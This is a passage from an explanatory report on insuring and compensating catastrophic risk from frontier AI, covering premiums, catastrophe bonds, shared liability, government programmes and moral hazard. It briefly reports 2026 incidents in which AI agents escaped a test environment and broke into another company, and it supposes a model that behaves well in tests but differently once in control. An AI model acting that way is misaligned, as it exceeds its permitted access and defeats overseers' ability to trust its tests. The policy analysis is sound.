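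The chance of a loss is hard for insurers to estimate because they have few past AI losses to learn from, whereas car insurers have records of millions of collisions. The size of a typical loss is also unclear. Chatbots that make things up have cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars and exposed Google to a $110 million defamation claim. If an insurer estimates a 1% chance of a $10 million loss but fears that the true chance might be 2%, it could add $100,000 to the premium.

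Past claims also go out of date quickly. Insurers price cyber cover from historical claims and sell it for 12 months at a time, as Tracey-Lee Kus of Aon points out in Insurance Times. An analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that attackers needed more than two years to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw in 2018 and only about ten hours in 2026. Ransomware gangs used to need a skilled team, so small businesses were seldom worth attacking. If AI agents can do the team's work, an insurer can infer much less about next year from a small business's clean record.

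The return on capital depends mostly on whether claims arrive together. If claims from the 1,000 businesses are independent, a bad year is not much worse than a normal one. Even with a 2% chance of a claim per business, the insurer should expect 20 claims a year, and more than 35 only about once in a thousand years. It needs $350 million to pay 35 claims. Premiums supply $200 million of this, through charges for expected loss and uncertainty, and investors supply the other $150 million. If investors want a return eight percentage points above that of safe bonds, their money costs $12 million a year, or $12,000 per policy.

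But suppose all the businesses use the same AI model, and the danger is a single flaw that would harm all of them on the same day. Each one's chance of a claim is the same as before, but a bad year now costs $10 billion. Investors must supply $9.8 billion, which costs $784 million a year.

| Part of the premium | Claims arise independently | One flaw affects every customer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
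| Expenses | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Charge for uncertainty | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Charge for capital | $12,000 | $784,000 |
| Total premium | $262,000 | $1,034,000 |
| Share of the policy limit | 2.6% | 10.3% |

The premium almost quadruples although the expected loss is unchanged. If the original estimate of 1% is right, the insurer with the shared flaw pays out on average less than 10 cents in claims for every dollar it collects. Trout puts the normal target at 40 to 60 cents. A business would accept such terms only if it were very afraid of the loss or legally required to insure.

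The example exaggerates the cost for a large insurer with only a few AI customers, since the capital behind its home and car policies could also pay for an AI loss. It also leaves out reinsurance, which lets an insurer pass part of the risk to others. Neither that capital nor reinsurance helps much once AI policies become common, because every insurer and reinsurer would be exposed to the same few models. Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

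In 2025 the Geneva Association tested generative AI against nine criteria that insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk. AI failed three, passed one and raised difficulties on the other five. CSIS gives two slightly different lists of the failures, but both include the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's inability to see how its customers use AI.

### How much catastrophe cover insurers would sell

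Trout estimates that a few insurers would sell a frontier developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for about 6–10% of the limit per year. He expects the market would probably fail to supply enough cover if the law required much more than $500 million. He draws partly on conversations with insurers, and AIUC would probably gain customers if cover became compulsory. There are no published prices to check his figures against, so they are best treated as rough. OpenAI's reported $300 million policy is in the same range, although it was not written specifically for catastrophes.

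At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. The same cover would cost $0.9 million to $9 million a year at the rates Trout gives as typical for errors and omissions insurance, and $150,000 to $1.5 million at those for cyber insurance. Much of the $18 million to $30 million may pay for capital and uncertainty, so the price does not mean that insurers expect a catastrophe every 10 to 17 years.

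The largest developers could easily afford a premium of $30 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $30 million every four hours. Coverage is limited by a shortage of insurers willing to risk more than a few hundred million dollars on one AI company.

Trout thinks no company could insure itself for more than $20 billion, a figure he bases on older industries. The largest single policies he found cover airlines and nuclear operators for a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several. A frontier developer could reach $20 billion only if insurers came to see AI as they see aviation.

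American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe. Trout calculates very roughly that the limits on all their policies add up to between $30 trillion and $45 trillion. Insurers can promise far more than they own because hurricanes, car crashes and factory fires do not all happen at once. If insurers set money aside for one enormous AI claim, they could not use it to back their other policies.

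Insurers may not raise their coverage limits much as they gain experience. The American nuclear insurance pool offers hardly more cover today than it did in 1957, after adjusting for inflation, although it is now confident enough to keep more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers.

The wording of a mandate would affect what insurers would cover. Trout considers a law requiring AI companies in general to carry about $100 million of cover, with the usual exclusions allowed. He expects several insurers to compete for this business, some of them charging too little to win customers and collect data. But they would exclude catastrophes, so the law would mostly make companies buy cover for small accidents.

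He prefers a law that requires a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion in cover and forbids those exclusions. Since ordinary insurers would not supply that much, he wants the developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. If the developers failed to agree, the government could make insurance companies sell the cover jointly. Anything much larger would need money from sources such as the government or investors in catastrophe bonds.

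### How insurers priced four earlier risks

Insurers have covered dangerous new risks before, and Trout examines how well they priced cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He concludes that they do well with risks they have recognised, even those they cannot measure precisely, and badly with risks they have not thought of.

Cyber insurance has mostly been profitable. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports suggest that it did not raise prices substantially. Extensive exclusions and low limits for the worst cases helped keep the business profitable. But claims jumped in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the Covid-19 pandemic, because employees working from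 home were easier to attack, and counts this as a failure to foresee pandemics. That explanation is generous to the insurers, since they had agreed to cover attacks on company networks.

Life insurers came through the pandemic fairly well. They had expected one sooner or later, had modelled how many people might die, and in some countries had to hold capital for it. Companies that insured businesses against interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns, and lost heavily. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts read the wording differently. Insurers with silent AI cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI risks, could likewise find after an AI accident that they have to pay claims they thought they had not covered.

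Nuclear insurance provides the best evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe with almost no history. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This comparison depends on how well the 1981 study separated expected losses from the rest of the premium, because an insurer that charges heavily for uncertainty will seem to expect more accidents than it does. Core damage may also harm few people outside the plant, so a better estimate of its frequency does not show that insurers knew what the worst accident would cost.

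Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies without charging for it. The attacks that day cost them $32.5 billion. They then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

By 2001 insurers knew about terrorism but had badly misjudged how large an attack could be, whereas Trout treats it as a risk they had not thought of. Earlier attacks had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, but American insurers had not reacted much. CSIS describes how bombs in London in 1992 and 1993 drove reinsurers out of the British terrorism market, and the government had to help create a pool to replace them.

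Insurers already recognise many of the dangers of AI, including agents that escape from tests and models that might help to make weapons, both of which Anthropic's filing describes. On Trout's account, they should therefore be able to price AI risk fairly well, but the experience with terrorism suggests that they might identify the right danger and still greatly underestimate the losses.

### Can insurers tell a careful developer from a careless one?

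Weil argues that critics ask too much of insurers. In his view, insurers can cover a catastrophe without knowing its exact probability, as long as they can name a price they are willing to accept, and they can set it high where evidence is thin. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of satellite losses, and they covered nuclear reactors that had never melted down.

Weil would base the premium on what an insurer can observe before an accident: the computing power used to train a model, the model's results on capability and safety tests, and how widely customers use it. A developer whose systems were hard to assess would pay more, so it could save money by opening them to inspection. He proposes one-year policies to limit how far premiums could lag behind changes in the technology. He compares this to workers' compensation insurance, where the insurer estimates a company's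 payroll at the start of the year and adjusts the premium once it knows the actual figure.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity at Tufts University, are more doubtful. In a 2025 study, they looked at what cyber insurers had achieved. They expect AI insurers to find it very hard to price the risk of a particular company's technology, and to base premiums instead on facts that are easy to check, such as the company's size and the industries it serves.

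Both views could be right, because an insurer can make money without knowing which of its customers are careful. Suppose one developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $300 million claim, and another of the same size has a 1.5% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart could charge each of them $3 million, the average expected loss, and break even over time. It would be risking its own money on that price, as Weil asks. But the careful developer would pay twice its expected loss and the careless one only two-thirds of its expected loss, so neither would save anything by becoming safer.

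Trout accepts that pricing the technology will be hard, but adds that a government agency would face the same difficulty. He argues that even a crude premium makes a company pay more as its activity grows, which could discourage developers from releasing products too quickly or too widely. Insurers can also refuse cover to companies that lack particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do when they require multi-factor authentication, though this requirement may or may not have made insured companies safer. Engineers on loan from the developers could help a mutual insurer assess its members' systems.

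Gallagher Re's analysis supports Schwarcz and Wolff for now. The firm found that insurers cannot judge the most capable models, because developers restrict access to them and public tests have become too easy to reveal differences between them. However, this is mainly a problem for companies that insure a developer's customers, because an insurer covering the developer itself could make access to the model a condition of the policy. AXA XL already makes a similar distinction. Since 2024, it has offered an AI extension to its cyber policies for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

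## Can any feasible sum cover a catastrophe?

Insurers, developers and the government could together pay for an AI accident that cost tens of billions of dollars, and perhaps one that cost $100 billion. They could not realistically pay for one as costly as the Covid-19 pandemic, and no payment could compensate for human extinction. Catastrophe bonds, government cover and liability shared among developers would all raise the sum available. The government could also charge developers in advance for the risk of harm too large to compensate, which might prevent some of that harm.

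### Harms and funds on one scale

American state laws generally treat an AI accident as a catastrophe once it causes more than $1 billion of damage. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers roughly $3 billion, and the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost them up to $1.5 billion. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses Katrina as a reference point and warns that an AI system could help someone damage infrastructure on an even larger scale.

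Insurers have also estimated the cost of disasters that have not happened. Every year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) report that losses exceeded $240 billion in one modelled attack on nuclear power plants. In the 2026 scenario, which is more relevant to AI, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

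Friedman and Weil both cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. An estimate like this can include losses for which few people could sue, such as lower output across the economy. Courts would therefore probably award less if an AI model helped cause a similar pandemic, but even a tenth of the estimate would be $1.6 trillion.

The money available is much less than a catastrophe could cost. OpenAI's reported policy pays at most $300 million, and Trout doubts that any company could buy more than $20 billion of cover. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but treats catastrophic risk as a separate problem. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, by thezvi's calculation, but has promised to spend far more on computing power. A July 2026 industry report cited by CSIS outlines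 a scheme in which private insurance would pay the first $500 million and an industry pool would pay in the low tens of billions.

| Size | Harm | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 billion | The threshold for a catastrophe in American state laws | OpenAI's reported policy, $300 million |
| $1–20 billion | Insurers' losses from NotPetya, $3 billion | The most that insurers might cover for one company, $20 billion |
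| $20–150 billion | Hurricane Katrina, $125 billion | An industry pool, in the low tens of billions; the federal terrorism programme, $100 billion a year; Anthropic's funds, $131 billion |
| $150 billion–$1.5 trillion | The modelled attack on nuclear plants, over $240 billion | The surplus of all American property and liability insurers, $1.1 trillion, which also backs their other policies |
| Many trillions | Covid-19 in the United States, $16 trillion | The federal government, by taxing and borrowing |
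| No meaningful sum | Human extinction | None |

The federal government has no fixed limit on what it can pay, but $16 trillion is about half of what the American economy produces in a year. In a disaster of that size, most taxpayers would also be victims, so compensation would largely move money from some victims to others. The government could still help those who lost most, but it could not compensate the country as a whole for its losses.

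### What the 2026 break-ins cost

The AI break-ins of 2026 have so far cost little by comparison, although nobody appears to have published a total. CSIS reports that none caused substantial real-world harm.

The best-known figure is Hugging Face's demand that OpenAI provide $100 million of computing power to strengthen the defences of the wider AI community. Hugging Face also asked for a full log of what OpenAI's agents had done. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. The $100 million does not measure Hugging Face's losses, and the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for it instead of suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

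A lawsuit reported in September seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the case is without merit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued in November. He likens OpenAI's conduct to a public nuisance and wants the court to impose penalties linked to the money it made from high-risk parts of its business (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). OpenAI replies that California has singled it out for a problem that other major AI companies share.

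The legal penalties could therefore exceed the damage. An insurer that priced AI risk only from past losses would learn almost nothing from these incidents, even though they showed that agents could escape from a test environment and break into another company.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond is a security whose investors lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers already use these bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers issue them too, voluntarily or as a condition of a licence.

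The developer would sell the bond through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that keeps the investors' money in safe assets as collateral. Every year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If an event met the bond's definition of a disaster, the vehicle would release some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get their money back when the bond expired.

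The main advantage of a catastrophe bond is that the money is set aside before the accident, whereas an insurer might go bankrupt and a rival developer might fail to pay. The bond resembles the ring-fenced reserve described earlier, except that outside investors supply the money. An accident would therefore cost the developer's owners no more than it would without the bond, and only the size of the coupon would encourage them to be careful.

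**The coupon.** Investors in catastrophe bonds expect to earn several times what they expect to lose. AI Frontiers calculates the coupon as

*expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss*,

where both the coupon and the expected loss are yearly percentages of the collateral. It assumes an expected loss of 2% and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, which gives

*2% + 4 × 2% = 10%* and *2% + 6 × 2% = 14%*.

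Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of roughly 2 to 5, with the higher ones for new or poorly understood risks. Even so, the 2% is a guess, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check it against.

AI Frontiers then supposes that five leading developers would each pay about $10 million a year. Their combined $50 million would support about $357 million of collateral at a 14% coupon, or $500 million at 10%. A few insurers together might already sell a single developer that much coverage.

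The estimate depends on the $10 million, which is very little for a company with Anthropic's revenue. AI Frontiers treats the result as a minimum and thinks the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the same rates, $5 billion of collateral would cost the developers a combined $500 million to $700 million a year. The largest could afford that, but the collateral would cover only 4% of the cost of another Hurricane Katrina.

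Investors' willingness to buy is probably the tighter limit. They buy hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall sharply, so an investor who owned both AI shares and AI catastrophe bonds would lose money on both. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That might attract specialist funds, but they would want a higher coupon to cover the cost of the protection.

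AI Frontiers also argues that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might equally refuse to buy them because they could not estimate the risk or because they already owned too many AI shares.

A bond could pay out after a court awards damages, after a measurable event, or when AI losses across the industry pass a set level. Waiting for a court ties the payment to actual liability, but victims might wait years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, would release the money quickly, but the event might cause little harm, or a catastrophe might happen in a way the bond did not describe. If a bond had paid out whenever an agent escaped its test environment and entered another company's network, investors could have lost their money over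 the Hugging Face break-in.

Using total industry losses avoids arguments about which developer was at fault. But another developer's mistake could then trigger a payout from a careful developer's bond and make its next bond more expensive. AI Frontiers suggests combining the methods, so that a measurable event would move the money into escrow, where neither side could spend it, and a court would then decide who should receive it.

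Unclear policy wording can delay payment for years even in ordinary insurance. After the NotPetya cyberattack hit the drug company Merck in 2017, Merck's insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. CSIS notes that the dispute over about $1.4 billion lasted until January 2024, when the parties settled the day before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear it.

AI Frontiers would add a surcharge to the coupon on each developer's bond, based on an independent Catastrophic Risk Index. An industry consortium or standards body would compile the index from the work of safety evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous capabilities. With a risk multiple of 4 to 6, the incentive to be careful could be strong. A developer that cut the expected loss on a $5 billion bond from 2% to 1% would reduce expected payouts by $50 million a year but save $250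 million to $350 million on the coupon.

That saving depends on the index detecting the improvement. AI Frontiers compares the index to a credit rating, which is worrying if developers pay for it. Weil blames the lenient ratings before the 2008 crisis on issuers paying for their own ratings. It would be better for investors to pay, because they would lose money if the index made a dangerous developer look safe. A more basic difficulty, according to Carpenter and colleagues, is that bond investors, like insurers, normally estimate risk from past events.

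### Making rivals pay

Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on state guaranty funds, through which insurance companies pay the claims of a failed insurer's policyholders.

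Riskier developers would pay larger shares. The law could estimate risk with a formula that included the computing power each developer used, the size of its models and its revenue from AI, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges banks according to several measures of risk. The nuclear scheme instead charges the same amount for every large reactor.

Suppose the firm from the earlier example, with $10 billion of assets, causes its $100 billion accident and has no insurance. It pays $10 billion and goes bankrupt. Four rivals owe the remaining $90 billion. If the formula assigns 30% to each of two rivals and 20% to each of the other two, the first two owe $27 billion each and the other two owe $18 billion each.

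**The case for mutual monitoring.** The chance of such a bill gives rivals a reason to care about the firm's safety before an accident. The firm refused its $200 million precaution because it would save only $50 million a year, but the precaution would also save the rivals an expected $450 million a year. If the rivals contributed a little over $150 million, the firm would take the precaution, and the rivals would still be far better off.

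Rivals could instead threaten to withhold something the firm wanted, or let it belong to an insurance mutual only if it took the precaution. Friedman points out that many large American law firms belong to such mutuals even though they compete for clients. He also expects developers to share tools for detecting and controlling dangerous behaviour by AI systems. A company usually has little reason to give away a tool it has invented, but it would have a reason if an accident at a rival could cost it $27 billion.

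This might also ease the race between developers. A company that now moves staff and computing power from building models to making them safe risks falling behind rivals that do not. Under Friedman's scheme, those rivals would benefit from its caution, and the company could negotiate for the same caution in return.

In the example, the two rivals with the largest shares would each save $135 million a year from the precaution, and the others $90 million each. None would save enough to justify paying the full $150 million alone, so each has a reason to free-ride by waiting for the others to pay. Five companies can probably reach an agreement more easily than millions of potential victims could, but they would have to negotiate again for every precaution whose cost none of them could recover alone.

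Developers might also become less careful if they expected rivals to pay for their mistakes. Friedman's simplest answer is that the others should owe nothing until the responsible developer has lost everything. The firm in the example would then have $10 billion at stake with or without the scheme. If its rivals started paying once it had lost $5 billion, the precaution would save it $25 million a year instead of $50 million.

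However, Friedman is reluctant to insist on bankruptcy. A failing developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less careful company might buy its models and hire its staff. He therefore considers starting at a fixed sum instead, or letting a public authority decide. The developer that caused the disaster might have to repay its rivals over time. These exceptions could preserve useful research, but they would also let a large developer argue after a disaster that it was too valuable to go bankrupt.

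His formula also rewards caution less than he hopes, because computing power, model size and revenue measure a company's scale. A developer that spent $200 million on containing its models would owe the same share as before unless the formula also included some measure of safety.

Developers that are allowed to discuss safety might also collude on prices, release dates or how to keep out a new competitor. American courts usually judge safety agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would pass this test, but he would write an antitrust exemption into law to remove doubt. A broad exemption would make collusion easier, especially because an agreement to delay dangerous models may look much like one to limit supply. A narrower exemption could protect only agreements that a regulator had reviewed and published.

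A rival developer worth $20 billion could not pay a $27 billion bill. It would go bankrupt too, and somebody else would have to cover the missing $7 billion. Reactor owners avoid this because the law limits what they owe, especially in any one year. An AI scheme could include similar limits, but victims would then receive less money or wait longer for it.

The accident itself might reduce what the other developers could pay. If AI Frontiers is right that a catastrophe would cause AI shares to fall, those developers would owe billions just as investors became reluctant to lend to them. A flaw common to several developers' models could leave no financially sound company to pay the remaining damages. Even if five developers could each raise $100 billion, the combined $500 billion would cover about 3% of the estimated cost of Covid-19.

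Friedman acknowledges that his scheme cannot work alone. If courts rarely held developers liable, rivals would have little to fear. He presents the scheme as a layer above insurance, so any insurance the responsible developer had would pay first.

### The terrorism insurance programme

The American government already shares the cost of one kind of catastrophe, terrorist attacks, with insurers. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after insurers pulled back from covering terrorism. The programme requires certain insurers to offer this cover to businesses. After an attack, each insurer pays claims up to a deductible, set as a percentage of its premiums, and the government pays most of the rest.

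For example, if an insurer with a $1 billion deductible faces $6 billion of claims, and the government covers 80% of the amount above the deductible, the government pays $4 billion and the insurer pays $2 billion. Carpenter and colleagues explain that the Treasury must then recover much or all of its money through surcharges on future commercial insurance premiums, unless total losses exceed a threshold set by law.

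According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, the programme begins to pay once losses reach $200 million. Weil notes that total insurance payouts cannot exceed $100 billion a year. This cap is less than half the cost of the modelled attack on nuclear plants, though Weil points out that Congress could set a different cap for AI.

The programme expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026, the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). APPA, a trade association for public power companies, reports that senators also offered the extension as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

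The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program might already pay for some AI catastrophes. CSIS notes that it applies to cyberattacks that the government certifies as terrorism, so it could apply if terrorists used an AI model to disable a cloud provider. It presumably would not apply if a developer's own AI agents did the same by accident.

Congress could create a similar programme for AI, but a developer has far more influence over whether its model causes a catastrophe than the owner of an office tower with terrorism cover has over whether terrorists attack it. Cheap government cover would therefore weaken the developer's incentive to prevent harm, which matters more than the building owner's. According to the industry report cited by CSIS, the terrorism programme works as a subsidy in practice and has already produced some moral hazard.

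CSIS therefore prefers layered coverage like that for nuclear power, with federal money available only after private insurance and an industry pool have paid. It also wants the law to define in advance which kinds of model failure qualify, how large the losses must be and which official decides. Otherwise, it expects disputes like Merck's to take up much of the programme's first decade.

Carpenter and colleagues propose adapting the Treasury's annual terrorism survey to AI, with insurers estimating the losses from an imagined AI catastrophe and how those losses would be divided between themselves and the government. More than 700 insurers may have taken part in the terrorism survey in 2017, and the whole programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run. An AI survey could give legislators a better basis for choosing a cap than a round number, but it would estimate the cost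 of a specific disaster, not its likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that an AI catastrophe might be global or set off further disasters, which would make it much harder to describe than a plane crash in Virginia.

### Charging for risks nobody can insure

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government promise to cover catastrophes that private insurance cannot, and charge developers for this coverage. Every developer that trained a model using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. In principle, the fee would equal the harm the government expected the model to cause.

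Suppose a training run has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion. If the developer halved the risk, the fee would fall by $500 million, which is the whole benefit to society. Under a $50 billion insurance policy, the same improvement would save the developer only $25 million a year.

The fee would have this effect even if the government could never pay the $1 trillion, because it works like a tax on pollution. But the fees would not build a fund large enough to compensate victims. Collecting $1 trillion at $1 billion a year would take 1,000 years, and Trout proposes spending the fees on public programmes, above all safety research. Taxpayers would have to supply most of the compensation.

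Trout would base the fees on how bad each kind of disaster would be and how likely it is. A government agency would estimate the severity, and the government would survey experts, including the developers, about once a year to estimate the probability. Trout expects surveys to be cheaper than inspecting every developer and to reveal more of what the developers know. A developer could report that a risk was high without disclosing technical secrets.

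He would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. For example, if 30% of experts say that the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,000, but the average prediction was that only 15% would say so, the experts who gave that answer earn a bonus.

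This encourages honesty because people tend to think an opinion is more common if they hold it themselves. Someone who sincerely believes the risk is high should therefore expect that answer to be surprisingly common. The reasoning works only if respondents expect most others to be honest too, which is why Trout would make independent experts the great majority of respondents.

Developers pay the fee, so they have a reason to understate the risk in the survey. Trout suggests making the rewards for honesty very large or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second option, a developer could affect only its rivals' fees, so it might exaggerate their risks. Developers could also agree to give low estimates for one another, which Trout would deter with heavy fines and rewards for whistleblowers. He would also ban private polls of the experts just before the official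 survey, because respondents who had seen the results would no longer be surprised by common answers.

The method can reveal what experts believe, but even honest experts may be wrong. If nobody understands how a new model might cause a catastrophe, the average of the experts' estimates could be far too high or too low. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

He also recommends that the fee depend on computing power, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. A scale that used only this measure would charge careful and careless developers the same for equally large models. Trout criticises the government's old nuclear fees for this reason, since they depended on a plant's power output and did not reward its operator for running it more safely. He mentions individual fees but does not explain how the survey would assess each developer. The experts surveyed could assess each one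 separately, but those outside the company would need to know how it tested and secured its models.

Pricing extinction would be harder still. Suppose the agency counted only the 340 million people in the United States and valued each life at $10 million. Extinction would then cost $3,400 trillion, and a developer would owe $3.4 billion for a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. At one in 10,000, the fee would be $340 billion, which would stop almost any developer. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%. That figure covers all AI systems rather than a single training run, but if experts gave remotely similar answers in Trout's survey, the fee would amount to a ban. A legislature might want a ban in that case, but it would probably want to decide that itself.

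Trout argues that the government already insures AI developers without charging them. After a catastrophe, the government would face enormous pressure to help the victims and to rescue any company the economy depended on, and it cannot credibly promise to refuse. Developers that expect a rescue have less reason to be careful. A fee would at least make them pay for this protection in advance.

But the same political pressure could also keep the fee low. A government that would not let a major developer fail might also hesitate to charge it so much that it had to stop training new models. If developers expected Congress to cut an unaffordable fee, they would have less reason to reduce the risk to get a lower one. An indemnity with too low a fee could even be worse than no indemnity, if it protected developers from losses they could have covered themselves.

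Trout would include an expiry date, as in the laws on nuclear accidents and terrorism, or gradually shift more of the risk to the companies. Expiry dates do not seem to constrain Congress much. The nuclear law dates from 1957 and now runs to 2065, and the House has voted to extend the terrorism programme from 2027 to 2034.

Developers would want safety research that lowered their fees, but each might hope that another would pay for it. Trout proposes that the government match their contributions using quadratic financing, a formula that gives more public money to projects with several supporters. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. A developer could exploit the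 formula by dividing its contribution among organisations it secretly controlled, so the government would have to check who the contributors were.

### Does partial cover prevent larger disasters?

Weil argues that the same precautions often reduce both small and extreme harms. If so, insurance can help prevent disasters it could never pay for. Suppose the firm in the example could spend its $200 million a year on containing its agents during tests, and that this would halve both the 1% chance of a $100 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A policy of about $30 billion would be enough to make the firm take the precaution. Society would avoid $1 billion of expected harm a year, half of it from a catastrophe for which the policy could cover only 3% of the damage.

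The required cover does not have to equal the worst possible harm. This is the best reason to require insurance even if no feasible sum could compensate every victim.

The argument fails if extreme harms have different causes from smaller ones, as may be the case for some kinds of misuse. Trout warns that smaller harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. A model that behaved well in every test and in ordinary use, but acted differently once it controlled important systems, might cause no claims before the catastrophe. An insurer would have little reason to pay for research into detecting such a model. A developer might even spend less on that research if most of its safety staff were working on whatever lowered its premium.

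### Damages for near misses

Weil's proposal for near misses relies on punitive damages, which courts can sometimes add to compensation to punish and deter. The award would be proportional to the risk the developer imposed on everyone else.

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of an incident in which an agent escapes, and one such incident in 100 grows into a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, a year. After an incident that ended harmlessly, the court would award 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the developer would also expect to pay about $1 billion a year. Many developers could pay a $10 billion judgment, whereas a $1 trillion judgment would be uncollectable.

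This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the developer had an incident only once in 100 years, and one in ten incidents became a catastrophe, the risk would be the same but the damages for a near miss would be $100 billion. A developer with $10 billion of assets would again be judgment-proof. If catastrophes came without any near misses, courts would have nothing to punish.

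Trout also argues that Weil's approach would change the law far beyond AI and might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which courts have used to limit punitive damages. He adds that judges and juries would have to estimate the chance that an incident could have become a catastrophe, and that their estimates would vary widely. If a court thought that the Hugging Face break-in had one chance in 100,000 of causing $1 trillion of harm, it would award $10 million, which OpenAI could dismiss as a minor expense. If it put the chance at one in 1,000, it would award $1 billion.

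If awards are this unpredictable, developers might gain more from hiring better lawyers than from improving safety. Trout prefers his fee because developers pay it every time they train a large model, and because it shows which risks the experts consider most serious. But the fee depends on equally uncertain probabilities, which the government has to estimate before anything has gone wrong. A court considering a near miss can at least examine records of how the agents escaped and what stopped them.

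A victim that has lost little may have no reason to spend millions on a lawsuit, but California's action shows that a state can sue instead. The penalties Bonta wants would depend on what OpenAI earned from the risky parts of its business, and those earnings could be much more or much less than the risk it imposed on others.

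## Do insurers make the firms they cover safer?

Liability insurance can both strengthen and weaken a firm's incentive to take care. Insurers can encourage care by charging less for safer work, inspecting firms and refusing to cover unsafe ones. But they also pay for accidents that firms would otherwise have paid for, so firms have less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard.

In the earlier example, a firm with a $50 billion policy takes the $200 million precaution against its $100 billion accident because it saves $250 million in premium and $50 million in its own expected losses. But if the insurer cannot see whether the firm has taken the precaution, the premium stays at $500 million. The firm then saves only $50 million, so it does not take the precaution. Victims would still recover more money after an accident than they would without insurance, but the accident would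 be just as likely.

The insurer does not need perfect information, because the firm would take the precaution for any discount above $150 million, which is 60% of the fair discount. The insurer could also make the precaution a condition of cover, but it would still have to check that the firm complied.

The unmonitored policy does no harm in this case, because a $100 billion accident would bankrupt the firm whether or not it was insured. Moral hazard matters more for accidents that the firm could pay for itself. Suppose the firm also has a 10% chance each year of a $5 billion accident, and a security programme costing $150 million a year would halve that chance. An uninsured firm would run the programme, because it would reduce expected losses by $250 million a year. A fully insured firm whose insurer can't observe the programme would save nothing by running it, and would probably cancel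 it.

Insurers often limit moral hazard with a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. If the firm had to pay the first $4 billion of any claim, the security programme would save it $200 million a year and would again be worth running. But a deductible would not lead the firm to take the $200 million precaution, because it already stands to lose everything it owns in a $100 billion accident. Only an insurer that can observe that precaution could get the firm to take it.

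### The debate over regulation by insurance

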